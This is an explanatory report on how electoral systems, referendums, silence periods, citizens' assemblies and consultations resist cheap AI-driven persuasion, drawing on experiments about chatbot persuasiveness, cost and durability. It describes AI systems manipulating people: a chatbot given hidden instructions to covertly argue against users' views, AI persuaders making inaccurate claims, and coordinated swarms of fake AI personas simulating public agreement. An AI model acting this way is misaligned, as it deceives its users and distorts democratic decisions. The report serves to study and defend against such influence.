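# Which democratic institutions best withstand cheap mass persuasion?

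## What does it mean for a democratic institution to withstand persuasion?

Democratic institutions are the procedures by which a population turns its members' views into public decisions. They include elections, referendums, citizens' assemblies and public consultations. All of them attract mass persuasion, meaning attempts to change the political views or votes of large numbers of people through messages or conversations. The practice is old and expensive. Spending in the 2024 United States election cycle passed $15 billion, according to *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a sceptical review of AI's influence on elections. Much of that money may have achieved very little. The review cites a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, which found an average effect of zero on general-election votes.

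Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made mass persuasion cheaper because they can write political messages and hold conversations without a human operator. Synthetic persuasion is mass persuasion in which AI produces the messages or conversations. Its potential effect depends on both the AI and the rules that turn people's opinions into political decisions, which differ a good deal between democracies. For example, two thousand changed votes can reverse the result of one election but not another.

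### What has become cheap, and what has not

Writing a political message now costs almost nothing, and tailoring it to a particular reader or answering their replies costs little more. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost of one persuasive chat at about five cents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also reports that AI is now more persuasive in text conversation than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Speed is probably a large part of the reason, since the AI produced 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that legal drafting and the planning of signature drives are becoming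 cheaper too, so that one motivated person could do what once took a team of lawyers and organisers.

Getting people's attention is still expensive. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms for people willing to talk with a chatbot, and spent $199.74 to get 55 conversations, or $3.68 each with computing included. Recruiting through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys, lowered the cost to $2.39 each. Computing made up at most about two percent of the cost. An advertisement offering a dollar for taking part reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 wrote at least two messages. These trials used models that are now well out of date, but a better model does not by itself make more people click. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) identifies the same constraint, since long, information-dense conversations persuade best and it is unclear how many people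 would sit through one unpaid.

Chen and colleagues estimate from their recruiting costs that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. The comparison is somewhat doubtful because it assumes, as they acknowledge, that advertisements keep only 1 percent of their experimental effect in the real world while chatbots keep all of it. The median expert they surveyed expected advertisements to keep 14 percent, which would lower the advertising estimate to about $7.

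General-purpose chatbots are the one large exception to the scarcity of attention. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies that run them don't have to pay to start a conversation the way a campaign does.

Any loss of trust is harder to quantify. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain imagined being contacted about an issue by a campaigner or a campaign's chatbot. They viewed the contact less favorably when it was meant to persuade them and when it used AI. But such disapproval may not protect people much from being persuaded. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that introduced itself as AI was as persuasive as one that posed as a human.

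Verified identity is the one good that is still scarce, and its price depends on what counts as verification. Most online platforms check only that a new user can receive a text message. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) tracked the grey market in these checks for a year and found average prices of $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and identity rules are stricter. An electoral roll, by contrast, ties each vote to one eligible person, so a second phone number does not give anyone a second vote.

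### Persuasion, interference and suppression

Persuasion aims to change what voters want, whereas vote fraud and hacking aim to make the official result differ from what they want. The January 6 Select Committee's *Malign Foreign Influence*, an appendix to the congressional report on the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, describes a similar distinction drawn by the American intelligence agencies. They reserve "interference" for attacks on the technical side of an election, which includes registering voters, casting and counting ballots, and reporting results. "Influence" covers attempts to sway voters, candidates or the political process. The agencies found no indication that any foreign actor altered a technical aspect of the 2020 election, but they found ample evidence that Russia and Iran ran influence campaigns around it.

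Officials can recount ballots, audit machines and restore names to the roll, but a recount can't identify votes that a chatbot persuaded people to change, because those votes are valid.

Voter suppression falls between the two because it can use the same tools as persuasion. In 2024, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting, according to Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the research group The Future of Free Speech. Calls like these aim to keep people from voting without changing which candidate they prefer. Laws against impersonation and obstructing voters address them more directly than any electoral system could, so the comparison excludes such calls.

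### Resilience as effort

An institution is more resilient the more persuasion effort it takes to change its decisions, and the better it can correct decisions reached that way. The first part of this definition has a precedent in formal models. In *On the Robustness of Democratic Electoral Processes to Computational Propaganda*, Givi, Delabays and colleagues (2023) simulated an electorate and pushed some voters' opinions in one direction, increasing the push until the election result changed. They measured robustness by the size of the push required. In *Vulnerability of democratic electoral systems*, Raducha, Klamut and colleagues (2023) called a system vulnerable if it magnifies an outside influence when converting votes into seats. Neither study involved real voters responding to real messages.

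The second half matters because some decisions bind for longer than others. A parliament can repeal a law, and voters can dismiss a government at the next election. A referendum that takes a country out of a treaty is much harder to undo, even if the opinions that produced it lasted only two weeks.

This is a narrow definition. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) uses a broader one, the preservation of participation, representation and integrity in collective decisions. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, would probably consider the narrow definition beside the point, since he expects AI to damage democracy by eroding trust in institutions rather than by swinging results. He may be right, but we can estimate the effort per changed decision and use it to compare, for example, a silence period with a lottery-chosen assembly.

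A working formula breaks the effort into parts:

**votes moved = people who decide × reach × persuasive effect × persistence**

Reach is the share of the people making a decision whom a persuasion effort gets to read, watch or reply to its messages. Persuasive effect is the average change in those people's views or votes, in percentage points, compared with similar people the effort did not reach. Persistence is the share of that effect that remains after a given time, measured here on the day of the decision. Separating reach from effect follows an older idea in political science, which Chen and colleagues also build on, that a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it.

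The pivotal votes are the smallest set of votes whose change would alter an election's result. Persuasion can change the result only if it moves at least that many votes. Computer scientists call this number the margin of victory, as in *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015), although in ordinary speech the margin is the winner's lead. In a two-candidate race, switching slightly more than half the lead is enough, because each voter who switches takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the rival.

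In a hypothetical region with 1,000,000 voters, one of two candidates is on course to win by 3,000 votes.

- A campaign for the other candidate reaches 10 percent of voters, which is 100,000 people.
- Its persuasive effect is 5 percentage points, so 5,000 of them change their vote.
- Persistence to polling day is 40 percent, which leaves 2,000.

The pivotal votes number 1,501, and the result flips. Had the lead been 5,000, the same campaign would have needed 2,501 votes and failed.

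To move the 1,501 pivotal votes at these rates, the campaign must reach about 75,000 people. At the recruiting prices in Chen and colleagues' trials, that would cost roughly $180,000 to $276,000, including less than $4,000 for the AI itself. Because the terms in the calculation are multiplied together, a rule that halves any one of them doubles the number of people the campaign must reach. It probably more than doubles the cost, since the people easiest to recruit come first.

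Experiments often measure persuasion as movement on a 0–100 scale of agreement. A five-point shift on that scale doesn't mean that five in every hundred voters changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 will still vote the same way. Most of the votes that change come from swing voters, who could plausibly vote for more than one side in a given election. The formula also counts each person separately, so it leaves out persuasion that spreads from one person to the next.

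### Where each design acts

Electoral systems mostly affect how many votes are pivotal and where the pivotal voters live. Under plurality voting, the candidate or party with the most votes in a district wins, even without a majority. Plurality districts usually have one seat each, as in elections to India's lower house. Proportional representation (PR) gives parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes, within large districts or, as in Israel, across the whole country. Many PR systems add an electoral threshold, a minimum vote share below which a party wins no seats. The systems differ mostly in how seats respond to small shifts in votes, which can be worked out by arithmetic.

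A runoff is a second vote between the leading candidates, held when nobody wins a majority in the first. Ranked ballots let voters list candidates in order of preference, and in the most common version, a ballot moves to the voter's next choice when their first is eliminated. Both systems change which votes are pivotal. A runoff also takes place some weeks after the first vote, so it matters how long the effects of persuasion last.

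In a referendum the electorate votes directly on a question. A citizens' initiative is a referendum that members of the public force onto the ballot by collecting signatures. As many people decide as in a national election, and the pivotal votes are again just over half the national lead. A referendum probably differs from an election in how strongly persuasion affects votes and in how hard the outcome is to correct later. The effect of persuasion may be larger when the question is unfamiliar and party loyalty offers less guidance.

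A silence period is a legal ban on campaigning, and often on publishing polls, just before and during voting. It reduces reach in the last days. It also lowers persistence by giving the effects of earlier messages time to fade, regardless of the messages' merit.

Citizens' assemblies should limit a campaign's reach, because it cannot know in advance whom to target. Members are ordinary people, often around a hundred, chosen by lottery, a method called sortition. They hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. But in a group this small, a handful of members may decide the outcome, and a persuader who did reach them would need very few conversations.

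An open consultation invites anyone to comment on a proposal, and officials then weigh the comments. Because the number of participants is not fixed, a manipulator can add synthetic participants, fake people run by software, instead of persuading real ones. At the Cambridge prices, getting 10,000 of them through phone checks would cost about $1,000 in Britain and $49,000 in Japan. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a crowd might work, based more on current capabilities than on recorded events. AI personas with lasting identities and memories would coordinate towards one goal while varying their tone, so that real participants and officials would see what looks like independent agreement.

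### Resilience to what?

Persuasion is how societies settle disputes without force, as Simon and Altay point out, so resilience has to be weighed against responsiveness, the ease with which honest argument can still change a decision. A constitution that permanently fixed every party's seats would be perfectly resilient by the definition above, but it would not be democratic. A milder version of the problem appears in Givi and colleagues' simulations, where electorates that leaned strongly towards one party were very hard to sway, simply because so many voters would have had to change their minds. An honest challenger with a good case would have faced the same difficulty.

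The relevant distinction is between rational persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as influence with transparent goals, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, and deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, is a special case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the question of whether everything that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion counts as manipulation. An emotional but truthful appeal, for example, is hard to classify. Institutions cannot observe how a voter reasons, but they can affect whether opponents have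 time to answer a false claim, whether speakers are who they say they are, and whether people hear more than one side.

Evidence from AI conversations suggests that voters are poor at filtering out false claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. So an institutional design that leaves each voter alone with a fluent persuader probably gives honest arguments little advantage over dishonest ones.

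The test for each design is whether it raises the effort of manipulating a decision by more than it raises the effort of changing it honestly. Suppose two reforms both cut the votes a manipulative campaign gains from 2,000 to 1,000. The first also cuts an honest campaign's gain from 2,000 to 1,000, while the second cuts it only to 1,800. Both are equally resilient to manipulation, but only the second filters it from honest persuasion. Very few studies measure both effects for a real institution, and for most designs the effect on honest campaigns has to be inferred by argument.

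When opposing campaigns use equally good tools on the same voters, each takes back much of what the other gains. If one side moves 2,000 votes and the other moves 1,800 back, the net change is 200. This offers real protection, and may partly explain why heavy campaign spending shows such small effects. But it requires the two sides to be roughly equal. One side may have a much better system, or may be the only one with money, as can happen in an obscure local vote. Honest campaigners also rule out impersonation and deception, and Schroeder and colleagues add that online platforms often reward outrage over civil argument, so an honest campaign may not cancel a manipulative one of the same size. Even when both sides have equal access, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if they rent their models from the same few companies, those companies can favor one side by deciding which positions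 the models will argue for.

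## How far can AI persuasion move voters?

In experiments that pay participants, one conversation with a persuasive AI moves people's opinions on policy by around ten points on a 100-point scale. It moves their candidate preferences less, and most of the change fades within months. When people use a chatbot for their own purposes, and the AI has to wait for a chance to bring up politics, the effect nearly disappears. The main uncertainty about AI and elections is therefore now how many voters persuasive AI will reach, more than how much it can change their minds.

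### Opinions on policy

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The chats took nine minutes on average. In the last experiment, the most advanced models moved people's opinions 8.6 to 11.8 points more than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

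Reading a 200-word message written by the model produced about two-thirds of the effect of chatting with it. The chat was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. The two results may be compatible, because reliably detecting a three-point advantage takes a very large sample.

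Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added even less, 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. A law that stopped campaigns from giving a chatbot personal data would therefore do little to weaken the chatbot's arguments, though it might make persuadable voters harder to find.

Training and prompting mattered much more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, while the researchers estimate that ten times more computing power would add only 1.6. They also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial one, so a campaign does not need the cooperation of a leading AI company. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai,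 2025), a commentary on this research, a model that combined all the methods was less accurate but could shift opinion by an estimated 16 points, or 26 among people who began by disagreeing.

### Candidates in three elections

People usually know more and feel more strongly about candidates than about policy proposals. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two main candidates. The experiments included 2,306 people before the 2024 American presidential election, 1,530 before the 2025 Canadian federal election and 2,118 before the 2025 Polish presidential election.

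The main figure is the gap, after the conversation, between people who talked with one candidate's AI and people who talked with the other's, so the effect of a single AI is about half as large. On a 0–100 scale of preference between the candidates, the gap was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. The gaps in stated votes were similar. In the United States, Kamala Harris's share was 3.1 points higher among people who had talked with her AI than among those who had talked with Donald Trump's. The equivalent gaps in Canada were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

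The American effects were probably so much smaller partly because Americans had already made up their minds. Their preferences before the conversation explained 94 percent of the variation in their preferences afterwards, compared with about 79 percent in Canada and Poland. Some American conversations were also about the candidates' personalities, which moved people roughly half as far as policy did, whereas the Canadian and Polish ones usually covered the issue each voter cared about most. But even the American policy conversations produced a gap of only about four points, so the topic can't explain most of the difference. The same team found much larger effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where voters could rely less on party loyalty.

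The American effect was still about four times that of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

The AI persuaded voters mostly with facts, or at least claims that looked like facts. When Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. Without facts, the AI arguing for Nawrocki moved his supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. Most of the claims were accurate, but Vargiu and Nai note that the AIs arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones in all three countries.

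### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several groups of people on ten British policy questions. Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, and the AI moved it 8.2 points more. They also ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants to find the most persuasive tenth, and the AI moved opinion 5.6 points more than this group did.

The strongest opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The AI beat them by 4.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which may have been chance.

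The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and reply time. The difference was then 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6), and the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Its advantage over experts therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver in a few minutes.

This is mildly good news for institutions that limit speaking time. A public hearing that gives everyone three minutes already imposes a similar limit, although the experiment covered only text chats between strangers. The result is less reassuring for private messages, because a slowed-down AI is still as persuasive as a coached champion debater and can hold thousands of conversations at once.

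### How long the effects last

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a similar interval in Lin and colleagues' American experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), or 14 percent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

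The earlier example of a region with a million voters assumed persistence of 40 percent, which fits a campaign that talks to voters about a month before they vote. If the campaign had talked to them ten months before, it would have changed about 700 votes instead of 5,000, less than half of the 1,501 it needed. A campaign with a limited budget should therefore save most of its conversations for the last few weeks.

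These figures describe people who had only one conversation. None of the three follow-ups tested whether reminders would make the effects last longer or whether a rival campaign would make them fade faster.

### From opinions to actions

Getting people to act is a different task from changing their minds, and AI appears to be good at both. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted about something neutral. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The people the AI tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment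 and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

The methods that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. In the second experiment, asking the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, they could have missed a moderate one. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

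The formula in the previous section counts only changed minds, so it leaves out the effect of mobilizing existing supporters. Mobilization matters most where few people take part, as in signature drives, consultations and low-turnout elections. It may help in larger elections too, since the AIs in Lin and colleagues' study raised the stated likelihood of voting among American supporters of the candidate they promoted by about 2.5 points. It also matters less to the persuader if the effect fades, because a signature still counts after the signer loses interest.

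### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic of conversation, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let participants choose it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice features, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use it. Although they offered payment, only 4,423 people enrolled.

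After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers divided the 3,160 active participants at random into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally.
- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
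- The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end of the experiment had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The treatment ran from August 5 to September 28, 2026, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week on any subject. Three questions measured participants' opinion of basic income. Hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), with a confidence interval from very close to zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412), about ten times as much.

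Velez and colleagues also treated one of the questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot measure. Hidden persuasion shifted the vote by 1 point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). The interval for hidden persuasion includes zero, but also effects large enough to decide a close election.

The models themselves were persuasive enough. When the researchers tested them beforehand in ordinary paid conversations about basic income, they moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. The tenfold gap seems to have three causes, each of which cut the effect to about half or less:

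- **Exposure.** Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned. This was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot to create more openings. Adjusting for people who never received an argument doubles the estimated effect to 0.068.
- **Fading.** Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14, about twice as large again. This step is less certain than the first, because the researchers did not randomly assign who had a recent opening.
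- **Brevity.** The AI wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in each conversation where it raised the subject, compared with 212 in the open one.

More frequent exposure did not seem to make persuasion more effective. People whose usual topics offered the most openings for persuasion had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose topics offered the fewest, but their opinions did not shift any more.

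The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterward. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first results were so small. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as in the other experiments, the 21 points would have fallen to about 8 after a month, which is still far more than 1.

Basic income was also supposed to be an easy case, since few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects and fewer openings for persuasion in a prominent or polarized election. Only 0.7 percent of the conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. According to Anthropic figures they cite, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September were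 about elections or voting, and about one in ten thousand asked for a voting recommendation.

A company could try harder than this, for example by training its model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. But even with just an instruction, users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Outsiders could also check for hidden persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers.

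Even so, a small effect on a very large audience could matter. Suppose 300,000 of the million voters in the earlier example use the same chatbot, and its hidden instructions shift their votes by 1 point. That is 3,000 votes, twice the number needed to change the result. The shift would probably be smaller in a real election, because the issue was an easy one. But very few other actors have an audience of this size.

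### Texting voters in 2026

Campaigns have to start the conversation themselves, often by text message. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and that some now reportedly use AI to answer voters' replies. One of their examples is a case study by the company Convos on the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election.

Texting about 1.17 million voters in that race reportedly led to about 21,300 conversations, at a cost of about $84,000. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients ended up in a conversation, and each conversation cost about $3.94, close to the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid using ads on Meta's platforms.

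These figures are for conversations, not changed votes, so we have to assume how large the effect was. If the conversations shifted the vote by four points, they changed about 850 votes at $99 each, almost the same as Chen and colleagues' estimate of $100 for video advertising. Four points would be high for an American presidential race but may be reasonable for a judicial election, where many voters know little about the candidates. If only a third of the effect lasted until polling day, the conversations changed fewer than 300 votes.

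Switching 850 votes could overturn a lead of just under 1,700, but statewide races are rarely that close. To overturn a lead of 20,000, the campaign would have to switch about 10,000 votes, which would take 250,000 conversations. At the same response rate, that would require texting nearly 14 million people, more than twice the population of Wisconsin.

### Does exposure matter more than persuasiveness?

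Numbers like these support the sceptical case in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, where Simon and Altay argue that mass persuasion has always been difficult because people pay little attention to political messages and rarely change their minds, and that AI removes neither obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI out-persuades experts, but they reach a similar view. They point out that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than how persuasive it is, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

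In the experiments, a conversation with a leading AI was a little under three times as persuasive as one with a random member of the public. By comparison, the Wisconsin campaign would have had conversations with 55 times as many people if everyone it texted had taken part.

There are two good replies to the sceptics. One is that AI could reach more voters. The poor record of campaign contact mostly predates chatbots that people consult every day, and voters who ask a chatbot for advice are already paying attention. Velez and colleagues, whose results are the best evidence for the sceptics, expect more opportunities for persuasion as people use AI in more parts of their lives. The other reply is that the average election is the wrong test, because a campaign that can move 850 votes could easily decide a council seat or a local referendum, even though it would be irrelevant in most statewide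 races.

On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right about large national elections, at least where campaigns have to find their own audience. Their case is weaker for small or obscure votes, and for elections in which a chatbot company decides to interfere.

### Dislike and warnings

Public disapproval might also limit AI persuasion. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* asked 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain about a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. On a seven-point scale, American respondents rated contact by an AI chatbot 0.58 points less acceptable than contact by a human, and British respondents 0.55 points. When the contact came from AI, respondents also thought worse of the organization responsible and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future.

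However, they were no less willing to take part in the conversation. If people behave as they say they would, disapproval will damage a campaign's reputation more than its reach. A campaign can avoid even the damage to its reputation by hiding who is behind its messages.

Warnings look more promising. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one on housing policy and the other on 15 political questions. Before talking with the AI, some people read a short notice explaining that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. The notice cut the AI's persuasive effect by 48 percent (37 to 60). Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference.

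The content of the notice seems to matter. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that a label that only identifies a chatbot as AI may do little. Knowing about the motive does not fully protect people either. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed some of their votes (Nature Asia, 2025).

If the result holds outside paid experiments, a warning would double the number of conversations a campaign needs, with almost no burden on the public. But someone would have to make sure voters saw it, because a manipulative campaign has no reason to show it. People might also stop noticing a warning that appeared in every chat.

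It is also unclear whether warnings filter out manipulation or just weaken persuasion in general. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's overall trust in AI, which suggests the notice did not make them suspicious of everything a chatbot tells them. But the study did not compare the notice's effect on honest and misleading arguments. If the notice halves the effect of both, an honest campaign would lose as much as a dishonest one.

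## Does polarization protect voters from persuasion or expose them to it?

Polarization does both. Committed partisans rarely change sides, so a campaign in a polarized country has fewer voters it can persuade. But if the two sides are also evenly matched, persuading a few voters can be enough to change the result. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how close the election is and whether the campaign can find the voters who are still open to persuasion.

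"Polarization" has several meanings. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties, and it can rise while people's views on policy stay the same. Ideological polarization is the distance between the parties' policies or between voters' opinions. Some theorists also call a public polarized when it is split evenly on a question, whatever the two halves think of each other. Hostility probably makes voters harder to persuade, while an even split makes the result close. A country can have one without the other, for example if it is bitterly divided 65 to 35.

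American voters are currently both protected from persuasion and exposed to it. Pew Research Center's *How Changes in Turnout and Vote Choice Powered Trump's Victory in 2024* reports that the vast majority of them stick with the same party from one election to the next. But the popular vote moved from a 4.4-point lead for Joe Biden in 2020 to a 1.5-point lead for Donald Trump in 2024.

### The arithmetic of a close election

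Suppose two regions have a million voters each. In both, one in ten of the swing voters a campaign contacts will change sides, and nobody else will.

| | Less polarized region | Polarized region |
|---|---|---|
| Swing voters | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| Winner's lead | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Pivotal votes | 10,001 | 2,501 |
| Contacts needed, swing voters only | about 100,000 | about 25,000 |
| Contacts needed, voters chosen at random | about 500,000 | about 313,000 |

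The polarized region is the easier target because its lead is 75 percent smaller, while its pool of swing voters is only 60 percent smaller. If its lead were above 8,000 votes, it would be the harder target.

A campaign that knows who the swing voters are needs a fifth as many contacts in the first region and about a twelfth as many in the second. Identifying swing voters therefore helps a campaign more as they become rarer.

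### What human campaigns achieve

The best evidence that partisans are hard to move comes from real campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2017) combined 40 American field experiments and is the source of the zero average that Simon and Altay cite. Contact by mail, phone, canvassing or advertising in the last two months before a general election raised a candidate's vote by an estimated 0.13 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that a campaign persuades one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

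They also ran nine studies with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. In most of these, voters first enrolled in online surveys with dozens of questions on different subjects, to make them less likely to connect the surveys with the canvassing. Canvassers then gave some voters a persuasive message and others a placebo, and the researchers compared the two groups' later answers. Combined with earlier experiments on personal contact, the late-campaign results gave an average effect of 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66).

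The same organization did change votes in other settings. Its canvassing raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing in late August won over some voters, but the effect had disappeared by election day, and the same canvassing no longer worked closer to the election. In the earlier experiments, campaigns on ballot measures moved the vote by an average of 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). The average for primaries was 4.5 points, but the interval (−1.4 to 10.4) includes zero.

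Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters in primaries and ballot measures have no party label to follow. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have also heard most of the arguments they care to remember, and these usually favor the party they already prefer. Rival campaigns did not cancel out the effects, because they didn't know which voters were in the treatment group and couldn't reply only to them. Voters weren't tired of canvassers either, since the vast majority had received no other persuasive visit.

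This still doesn't isolate the effect of polarization. Voters usually know less about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate, which alone could make them easier to persuade. The experiments also took place in a single country. Lin and colleagues' AI experiments also suggest that polarization protects voters, since the effects were much smaller in the United States than in Canada or Poland, but three elections are too few to separate polarization from the other differences between them.

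Advertising has similarly small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 real advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. The average advertisement moved the vote by 0.7 points, which may have been chance. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized online advertisements across precincts and also found a small effect, using actual votes instead of surveys.

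Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that independents responded about as much as partisans did, which is some evidence against the idea that partisanship protects voters from persuasion. But the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question. Independents moved 0.9 points more than Republicans, with a standard error of 2 points, so they could be several points easier to persuade.

Voters seem easier to persuade in less prominent races. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed tests of 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned the tests for their own use. The average advertisement's immediate effect on the vote was 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in other 2020 races and 2.3 points in 2018, when there was no presidential race.

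The effects would be smaller outside a survey, but advertisements were often 50 percent more persuasive than average or 50 percent less. Neither academic theories nor campaigners' rules of thumb reliably predicted which ones would do well. A campaign rich enough to test many advertisements and show the best one to millions of people could therefore gain enough votes to decide a close election.

### How many swing voters are left?

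The answer depends on whether we count voters who changed sides or all those who might. In 2024, 3 percent of Trump's 2020 voters switched to Kamala Harris and 5 percent of Biden's switched to Trump, according to a Washington Post analysis of Pew's data in the Daily Herald. *Cross-border political competition* repeats an older estimate that swing voters make up about 15 percent of eligible Americans.

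Even that may be too low. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked Swedish voters about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They secretly changed some of the answers to match the opposing side and asked the voters to explain the altered answers. The voters noticed no more than 22 percent of the changes, and their stated voting intentions afterwards suggested that more people were open to switching coalitions than polls implied. But the experiment measured those intentions immediately after the changes, and a campaign has no obvious way to swap a voter's answers.

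Campaigns must also identify these people, often with statistical models that score each voter on likely behavior. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an advertising program that the left-leaning group Acronym ran in five battleground states in 2020. Acronym looked for people with middling scores for supporting Trump and for turning out, who also probably paid little attention to politics or had no degree. The experiment included just under 2 million of the 31 million registered voters, or about 6 percent.

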